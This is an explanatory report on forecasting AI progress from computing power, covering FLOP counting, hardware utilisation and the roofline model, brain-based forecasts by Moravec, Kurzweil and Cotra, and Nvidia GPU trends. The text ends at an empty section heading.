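# Why operations per second is not enough to forecast AI progress

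## How computing power is counted and projected

Compute-based forecasting predicts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from the growth of computing power. It usually relies on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second, or the number a dollar buys. Both have grown roughly exponentially for decades, so a forecaster can extend the curve and estimate the year when some very large number of operations becomes affordable.

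The amount a machine can do with a given number of operations also changes. Programmers find methods that need fewer operations, engineers design chips for one kind of work, and a fast processor may spend most of its time waiting for data. How well operations per second can be used to forecast AI progress depends on how large these effects are and whether they follow their own trends.

### Operations and speed

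The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. Training an AI model takes some total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Operations per second is an imprecise unit. AI programs spend much of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Lennart Heim, who studies the role of computing in AI policy, points out in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that some people count this pair of steps as one operation and others as two. He adds that a figure in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) means little without the number format (how many bits represent each number), because chips process shorter numbers faster.

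Specification sheets give a chip's peak performance, the most operations per second it could do if it never waited for data. Nvidia's sheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that figure applies only to data with a particular pattern of zeros. For ordinary data the peak is half that, about 989 trillion, as Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Scale Your Model*, a guide to running AI models on many chips. They say the H100 usually achieves 80 to 85% of this lower peak. The advertised peak isn't always the most a chip can do, however. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training models with cheaper hardware, reports that a large matrix multiplication ran at about three quarters of the advertised peak on one Nvidia chip, the L40S, and at up to 108% on another, the 5060Ti.

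### Moore's law and price-performance

People often credit the growth of computing to Moore's law, and often misquote it. The law is the observation that the number of transistors on a dense chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the switches from which engineers build circuits. More of them can mean more memory or more processing cores, but doubling their number doesn't necessarily double the speed. Heim notes that the speed of general-purpose processors kept pace with Moore's law until about 2005 and then fell behind. AI researchers, however, switched to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and the speed available to them rose faster than transistor counts alone would suggest.

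A forecaster who wants to know how much computing power a budget will buy needs price-performance, the operations per second obtained per dollar of hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision by its inflation-adjusted purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, instead measures performance in bit-operations, which give more weight to operations on longer numbers, and averages over the chips that customers bought in each quarter. On that basis, performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

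Price-performance can also keep rising when transistors improve slowly. In a 2020 draft report on when highly capable AI might become affordable, the researcher Ajeya Cotra sketched how operations per dollar could grow 144-fold in about twenty years. Heim attributes a factor of only 3 to better transistors, a factor of 6 to chip designs suited to AI, and the remaining factor of 8 to makers and buyers spreading costs over more years and to economies of scale in production.

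### From a growth rate to a date

The inference under examination runs as follows. A forecaster measures the yearly growth factor of operations per dollar, then fixes a number of operations thought sufficient for some ability, such as an estimate of what the human brain performs. If that number is R times what today's budget buys, and operations per dollar grow by a factor g each year, the date follows from

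years to wait = log R ÷ log g.

If an ability needs 1,000 times today's operations, and computing power grows 1.3× a year, the wait is 26 years. Setting the threshold ten times too low would make the forecast date about nine years too early.

Published forecasts include more factors, but many use the same basic calculation. The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, multiplies growth in the world's stock of AI computing power (2.25× a year) by growth in the leading company's share of it (1.5× a year). The result is growth of about 3.4× a year in that company's computing power, which the forecast extends through December 2027.

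One advantage of this method is that operations can be counted, unlike talent or good ideas. Heim lists many faults in the usual metrics but still considers computing power the most quantifiable input to AI. The record is also long. Cotra could look back over sixty years, during which operations per dollar improved about a trillionfold.

AI has improved as its computing power has grown. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers later found scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a model's performance from the computation and other resources used to train it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on both and concludes that few factors predict AI progress as well as computing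 power, provided that one adjusts the count for better software.

That proviso matters because Sutton's argument covers the direction of progress over decades but not its rate. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer applies more computing power to a given kind of method. A forecaster can't use it alone to work out how many operations the next method will need, and the threshold in the calculation above is a number of that kind.

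### The fuller identity

A better account of the resources behind an AI model multiplies four quantities:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency.

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real program achieves. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of operations that the methods of a chosen base year would need to match one operation today. It rises as better methods reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is therefore measured in base-year operations.

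Some round numbers show how the terms fit together. *GATE* takes an H100 to cost about $30,000 and to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. A budget of $100 million buys some 3,300 of them. Running for 100 days at peak speed, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. At a utilisation of one third, which is what Cotra assumed, the total is about 10^25. If methods have become three times as efficient since the base year, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25. (Networking, cooling and power would raise the bill for a cluster of this size.)

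Growth rates multiply in the same way, so the error from omitting one grows quickly. Suppose that hardware improves by 1.3× a year, close to the doubling time of two and a half years that Cotra assumed. In five years, operations per dollar grow by 1.3^5, or 3.7×. If better algorithms also bring a gain of 3× a year, they contribute a factor of 243 over the same period, for a combined gain of about 900×. With the same budget and the same chips, the thousandfold threshold is then about five years away instead of 26.

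The rate of 3× is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The studies that *GATE* cites found that the computation needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months. Those rates would reduce the 900 to between 50 and 380. Even at the slowest of these rates, algorithms contribute about 13× in five years, compared with 3.7× from hardware.

*GATE* notes that a better chip helps only those who buy it, while a better algorithm makes every chip already installed more useful. It represents algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, which it acknowledges is a simplification because some improvements help more at large scale than at small. The threshold is also somewhat flexible, because a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. *GATE* assumes that 10 to 100 times more computation at that stage can replace a tenfold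 increase in training computation. This substitution works only up to a few orders of magnitude, beyond which a harder task needs a larger training run.

Forecasts need to treat spending separately because it has driven much of the growth that people attribute to hardware. Epoch AI found that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown by about 4.2× a year for leading models since 2018. Faster chips contributed 1.41× a year, larger numbers of chips 1.69×, and longer training runs 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for little more than a quarter of the growth. Developers cannot keep increasing the number of chips they buy and the length of training runs at these rates indefinitely. Cotra set the ceiling on spending at about 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. A forecast that extends the 4.2× rate as if it came from faster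 chips alone will be too high once budgets stop growing.

### The roofline model

Utilisation may look like a minor correction, but for some programs it is the most important term of the four. A processor can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, and memory delivers them at a limited rate, the memory bandwidth. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a model that engineers still use:

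attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (operations per byte moved × memory bandwidth).

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the limit set by memory bandwidth is a sloped line and the limit set by peak arithmetic speed is a flat one. Together they look like the edge of a roof. A program under the flat part is compute-bound, while one under the slope is memory-bound, and adding arithmetic units won't make it faster.

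An H100 has roughly the proportions of a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. On such a chip, a task that does 2 operations for each byte it moves can reach 2 × 4 trillion, or 8 trillion FLOP/s, which is 0.8% of peak. To use the chip fully, a task needs at least 250 operations per byte.

Few simple calculations come close to the number of operations per byte needed to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. Austin and colleagues calculate that a chip does half an operation per byte when it multiplies two long lists of 16-bit numbers pairwise and adds up the results. Multiplying large matrices allows far more operations per byte, because the chip can use each number many times once it has loaded it. In a language model, the operations per byte of such a multiplication roughly equal the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the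 chip processes together. Training processes thousands of tokens at once, which is easily enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A model that writes an answer for a single user produces one token at a time, at about one operation per byte, and leaves nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle unless the operator groups many users' requests.

The model also explains why a processor with a higher peak FLOP/s may run some programs no faster. Williams and colleagues compared two generations of AMD's Opteron processor. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed of the older but the same peak memory bandwidth. The number of operations per byte needed to reach peak speed therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4, and programs below 1.0 could not benefit from the extra arithmetic speed. One example is multiplication with sparse matrices, which are tables made up mostly of zeros.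 This operation is common in scientific computing and does only 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte.

### Two tests of one machine

Public supercomputer benchmarks measure this gap. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful machines since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large, dense system of linear equations. Many operators also run the High Performance Conjugate Gradients benchmark (HPCG), which works on sparse data. *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS*, from the HPCG project, explains that when the number of equations doubles, Linpack does eight times as many operations on four times as much data. In HPCG, operations and data traffic grow at the same rate, so memory bandwidth strongly affects the score.

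LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads the TOP500 list of November 2026. Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, or 2.736 billion billion operations per second. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, about 80% of peak. On HPCG it reached 22.00 petaflop/s (0.022 exaflop/s), which was the best score in the world but only 0.8% of peak.

The other leading machines show that the ratio between the two tests is far from constant. These are results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), in petaflop/s:

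| Machine | Linpack | HPCG | HPCG as share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (United States) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (United States) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (United States) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's speed on Linpack but 92% of its speed on HPCG. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but about a third as fast on HPCG. A buyer who chose between Aurora and Fugaku by Linpack FLOP/s would therefore get the slower machine for sparse problems.

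HPCG is a severe test, so its 0.8% figure is not typical of useful work. The HPCG project describes Linpack as an optimistic target and HPCG as a lower bound for many applications. Most real programs fall between the two, and a forecaster has to know where in that range a given program falls.

The Linpack record is also becoming a poorer guide to the world's computing power. Only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest since it began, and the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the slowdown to AI data centres, which now take most of the new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

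### Utilisation in AI training

Training a large language model is much closer to Linpack than to HPCG, since most of the work is multiplying large matrices. It also runs on thousands of chips, which lose time exchanging results. The standard measure of how much of the chips' peak speed training uses is model FLOP utilisation, which a 2022 Google paper on the language model PaLM made popular. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the number of operations the model's arithmetic requires per token, multiplied by the tokens processed per second and divided by the peak speed of the chips. A common approximation for training is six operations per token for each parameter in use, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model.

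Recent figures vary widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35% for the main phase of training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, it assumes 5 to 20%, because the model spends much of that phase generating text. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40 to 70% for training frontier language models. AI 2027 assumed 40%.

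Part of the spread comes from differences in how utilisation is calculated. Chips often repeat some calculations to save memory, and the standard measure leaves out these repeats. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips where counting the repeats raised reported utilisation from 26% to 33%, close to a separate estimate of 34%. The result also depends on which peak speed is used as the denominator. The Beam report's figures are first-hand and come with a stated method, so they are better evidence than the broad range of 40 to 70%, but they cover only one model. A planning range of about 20 to 40% seems reasonable for the main phase of training, with lower values for reinforcement learning.

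An error of that size has a limited effect on a long forecast. If the forecaster assumed 40% utilisation and the true figure is 20%, the forecast date slips by about two and a half years when effective compute grows at 1.3× a year, and by about six months when it grows at 3.9×, the combined rate in the earlier illustration. Constant utilisation shifts the curve without changing its slope. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by only about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with usable estimates, so it has barely changed the slope. Utilisation also can't keep rising for long, because a run at 20% can improve at most fivefold.

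How to count the computing power used to run finished models is less settled. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. That capacity had grown 4.6× in a year, while the chips' total operations per second had grown 2.6×. A projection based only on operations per second would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

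## Forecasts of when computers would match the brain

Forecasters who use growth in computing power to predict when AI will match human intelligence need a threshold. For decades, they usually based it on the human brain, which proves that a physical system can produce human intelligence.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the classic forecast of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and programmers had already written robot vision software that does a similar job. Comparing the two gave him a rough estimate of how many computer instructions it takes to do the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

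The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina updates them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching a retina therefore takes

100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and multiplied, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

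Moravec's multiplication relied on the assumption that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The total allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody had written such programs for most of the brain.

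Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. The example is more useful as a warning about counting operations, because Deep Blue was worth only about 1,000 MIPS on other tasks, about 3,000 times less than at chess.

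Supercomputers could already reach a few million MIPS, but Moravec saw no reason for anyone to use a $20 million machine to do one person's work. He thought a machine equivalent to a brain would have to cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s, with 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

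The forecast date depends heavily on how quickly computing power doubles. By Moravec's count, an individual AI program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, so computing power had to grow by a factor of 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings, to match the brain. That would happen around 2016 if power doubled every year, around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and around 2033 if it doubled every two years.

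Moravec expected programs to keep up with hardware because he thought a lack of computing power had been holding software back. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Once AI programs had more computing power, they began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy disagreed. McCarthy considered existing computers fast enough and thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

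Moravec's forecasts had changed over the years. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million and thought it could close in ten years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and predicted AI of human ability around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but AI had not reached human ability by then.

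### Kurzweil's date and the hardware that arrived

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's speed and assumed that computing would improve faster. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much computing power by 2049, which would require a doubling about every nine months for 26 years.

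Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a price of about $10,000 for Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.

| | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for a brain | 10^14 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Forecast date for $1,000 | 2020s | 2023 |
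| Cost at the V100's price (2020) | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Cost at the H100's price | $3,000 | $600,000 |

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Computing on an H100 costs three times what he forecast, a gap that would close in under three years at the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured. Kurzweil's forecast was off by a factor of about 600, which would take about 16 years to close at the same rate. This comparison makes both forecasts look better than they were, because the chips' figures are peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, while Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer.

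Both men estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-like program, which is a poor guide to the computation needed to produce one. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, then copy the result into each machine, but he did not account for this training when he forecast the date. A computer of that size would do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, well above the roughly 10^23 that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

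### How far apart the brain estimates are

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities. The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s (AI Impacts, 2015).

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what the computer has to copy. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing speed needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. They arrived at 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the neurons' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for a model that includes their metabolism. In 2018 Eric Drexler estimated only the speed needed to match the brain's performance. He compared AI programs with the neural tasks they resemble and concluded that less than 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

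Carlsmith was also interested in performance. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. One of his methods estimates the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, such as the signals between neurons, in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, as Moravec did. A third uses the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

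Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates from modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggested 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and less than 10% likely that they require more than 10^21. He trusted estimates scaled up from the retina less, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently.

Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has all the memory and communication it needs, which real machines often lack. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith also stressed that creating suitable software might be very hard. Computers in 2020 already reached the speeds he found most plausible, but he did not conclude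 that human-level AI was close.

A tenfold difference in the threshold shifts the forecast date by 8.3 years if operations per dollar double every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, or by 5.8 years if they grow 49% a year.

| Range of estimates (FLOP/s) | Years at a 2.5-year doubling | Years at 49% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's plausible range, 10^13 to 10^17 | 33 | 23 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's levels, 10^18 to 10^25 | 58 | 40 |
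| Whole AI Impacts review, 10^12 to 10^28 | 133 | 92 |

How far a wrong threshold shifts a brain-based forecast depends on how quickly computers improve. A common defence of these forecasts is that exponential growth keeps the shift small. In an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a dialogue, a fictional Moravec argues that an error of three orders of magnitude changes the date by only ten years. That is true if computer performance doubles every year, but with a doubling time of two and a half years, the same error changes the date by 25 years.

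### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Arithmetic operations per second may also be the wrong measure, because much of what a large computer does is move information around, and the same may be true of a brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares the two in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of the Graph 500 benchmark. In that benchmark, a supercomputer searches a large random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second.

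A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is itself a network, and each spike that crosses a synapse can count as one traversed link. AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The fastest computer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10^13. On this measure, a brain was about one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

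This measure is appealing partly because spikes are easier to count than "operations", since nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. The range is therefore narrow, spanning a factor of 36, or 13 years of progress at one doubling every two and a half years. But the calculation ignores communication inside neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the benchmark. It uses the firing rate of neurons as a stand-in for the rate at synapses. It also ignores the shape of the network, although a point in the benchmark has about 32 links and a neuron has several thousand.

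To convert the result into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio the brain performs 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which extends from the upper part of Carlsmith's range to slightly beyond it. The conversion works only if brains need arithmetic and communication in the same proportion as supercomputers, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether they do.

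Switching to TEPS moved the forecast a little later. At 2015 prices, hardware that matched the brain's TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Katja Grace (2015) assumed that this price would fall tenfold every four years, which she called a fairly wild guess, and expected it to reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. Moravec's estimate implied that hardware had already reached that price, and Kurzweil's implied that it would in about four years. Grace considered these dates pretty close together. Their agreement is some reassurance about the hardware, but none of the calculations includes the time needed to find the software.

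### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in the report she drafted in 2020. For her threshold, she estimated the total operations needed to train a brain-like program, rather than the speed needed to run one. Training a program can take far more operations than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

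Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biological quantities that might indicate the amount, and called them anchors. Epoch AI summarises them as follows. The figures are medians, after Cotra's adjustments, for a model trained with the methods of 2020.

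| Anchor | Training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

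The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It could be about a second for predicting the next word and years for a skill like running a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and regarded the length of the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

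Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training run. Her model included cheaper hardware and larger budgets. It also included algorithmic progress, which Moravec and Kurzweil had left out of their calculations. She assumed that better methods would halve the operations needed every two to three years, up to a cap that depended on the anchor. With a halving time of two and a half years, the requirement falls by a factor of 1.32 each year and 16 in a decade.

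Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, but they couldn't work directly on reducing the computation needed for a transformative model when nobody had trained one. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reproduces, she acknowledges that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

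The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

A halving time treats better methods as reducing the computing power that a known procedure needs. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew a procedure for building a mind. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the supply of computing power, but they have no comparable graph of knowledge and know almost nothing about how it affects the hardware required. Either gap is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

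Yudkowsky compared forecasting from operations to forecasting from energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use operations just as differently, and that comparing operations seems reasonable only because people understand the details less well. He also expected estimates based on today's best method to tend to be too high, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they have.

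Yudkowsky's most concrete argument applied Cotra's rate to the past. He reckoned it implied that methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, a programmer with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021. Yudkowsky found this incredible, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. He had a point, because a multiplier can describe a drop in the computing power needed for something old methods could already do, but it poorly describes a result they couldn't reach with any realistic amount of computing power.

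Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this missed the purpose of the report. He valued the calculation as a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI. If training an enormous network with roughly known methods would work, then by the time a developer can afford to do it, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper route. Unknown better methods would make the true date earlier, but the bound would still hold.

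Karnofsky also responded to the 20-watt comparison. He wrote that energy would interest him if AI had improved systematically as it used more power and had become insect-like at about an insect's level of consumption. He thought AI had shown this kind of pattern with computation. He also considered Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive compared with the common view that nothing of the sort was close.

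One commenter on the reply said that the anchor based on evolution could be a correct upper bound and still be too high to be useful. Karnofsky answered that even this anchor implied roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI within the century. Another commenter thought that suitable training data and environments might run out before computing power did, in which case the forecast date would be too early.

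Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether the known route would work at all, since there is no bound if it doesn't. Yudkowsky suspected that scaling up the exact design of GPT-3 would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender. Later events favoured Karnofsky. Astral Codex Ten finds that progress since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better methods, with no change of paradigm. Yudkowsky was still right about the direction of the error.

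On balance, Cotra regarded her result as a rough central estimate, not purely as a bound. She expected that omitting some factors would make her dates too late and that omitting others, such as regulation or a lack of data, would make them too early.

### Which inputs proved wrong

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader of her post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years. The reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla and others that newer data suggested a doubling time of about one year.

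Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. In 2025, John Crox graded a successor to her model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Crox used Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and projections of what companies planned to build. Astral Codex Ten applies his findings to Cotra. She and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but Crox's figure was 10.7×. Better algorithms contributed 3.0× a year, compared with the forecast of about 1.3×. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

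GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is close to 10^35, which is twelve orders of magnitude more. Developers would need 22 years to close that gap at a steady 3.6× a year, but 12 years at 10.7×. Correcting only the algorithm term shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. Cotra's own date was later than the 22-year figure suggests because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When Crox ran Davidson's model with the measured rates, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

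The strange-looking anchors distorted the forecast less. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only a human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same date. It is still hard to tell whether Cotra's weighting was sound or lucky.

At least one of Cotra's other inputs was wrong in the opposite direction. She had assumed that the training data a model needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in proportion, which increases the computation needed to train a network of a given size.

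Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had also noticed that Cotra spread her thresholds over more than ten orders of magnitude but entered the rate of algorithmic progress and the halving time of computing prices as single values. This made the model overconfident about the pace of change, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

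## Nvidia's data-centre chips, 2007 to 2025

A chip's arithmetic speed, memory and price change at different rates, so a forecaster has to choose which trend to extrapolate. The brain-based forecasts used a single rate of hardware improvement. Nvidia's chips provide the clearest record of these trends, since the company sells more than 90% of data-centre GPUs.

### Growth rates of 102 chips

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compiled the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They recorded peak performance because no benchmark covers the whole period. For each quantity they fitted an exponential curve,

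value = α × e^(βt),

where t is the year. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope β. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For 16-bit arithmetic β is about 0.484, so speed grew 62.3% a year.

| Quantity per chip | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51.4% | 1.67 |
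| 64-bit, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.79 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 |

The fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in 16-bit speed (on the logarithmic scale), 73% of that in bandwidth and only 54% of that in price. Using only the fastest chip of each year raises the growth rates to 68.7% for 16-bit speed and 29.6% for bandwidth, so 16-bit speed still grew much faster.

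The 16-bit and 32-bit rows each combine several kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed in the 16-bit row for earlier years. From 2017 the 16-bit row uses the speed of Tensor Cores, special units that multiply small matrices. The 32-bit row switches to Tensor Cores in 2020, using their TF32 format, which actually has 19 bits. Part of each growth rate therefore comes from these one-time changes.

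### Huang's law

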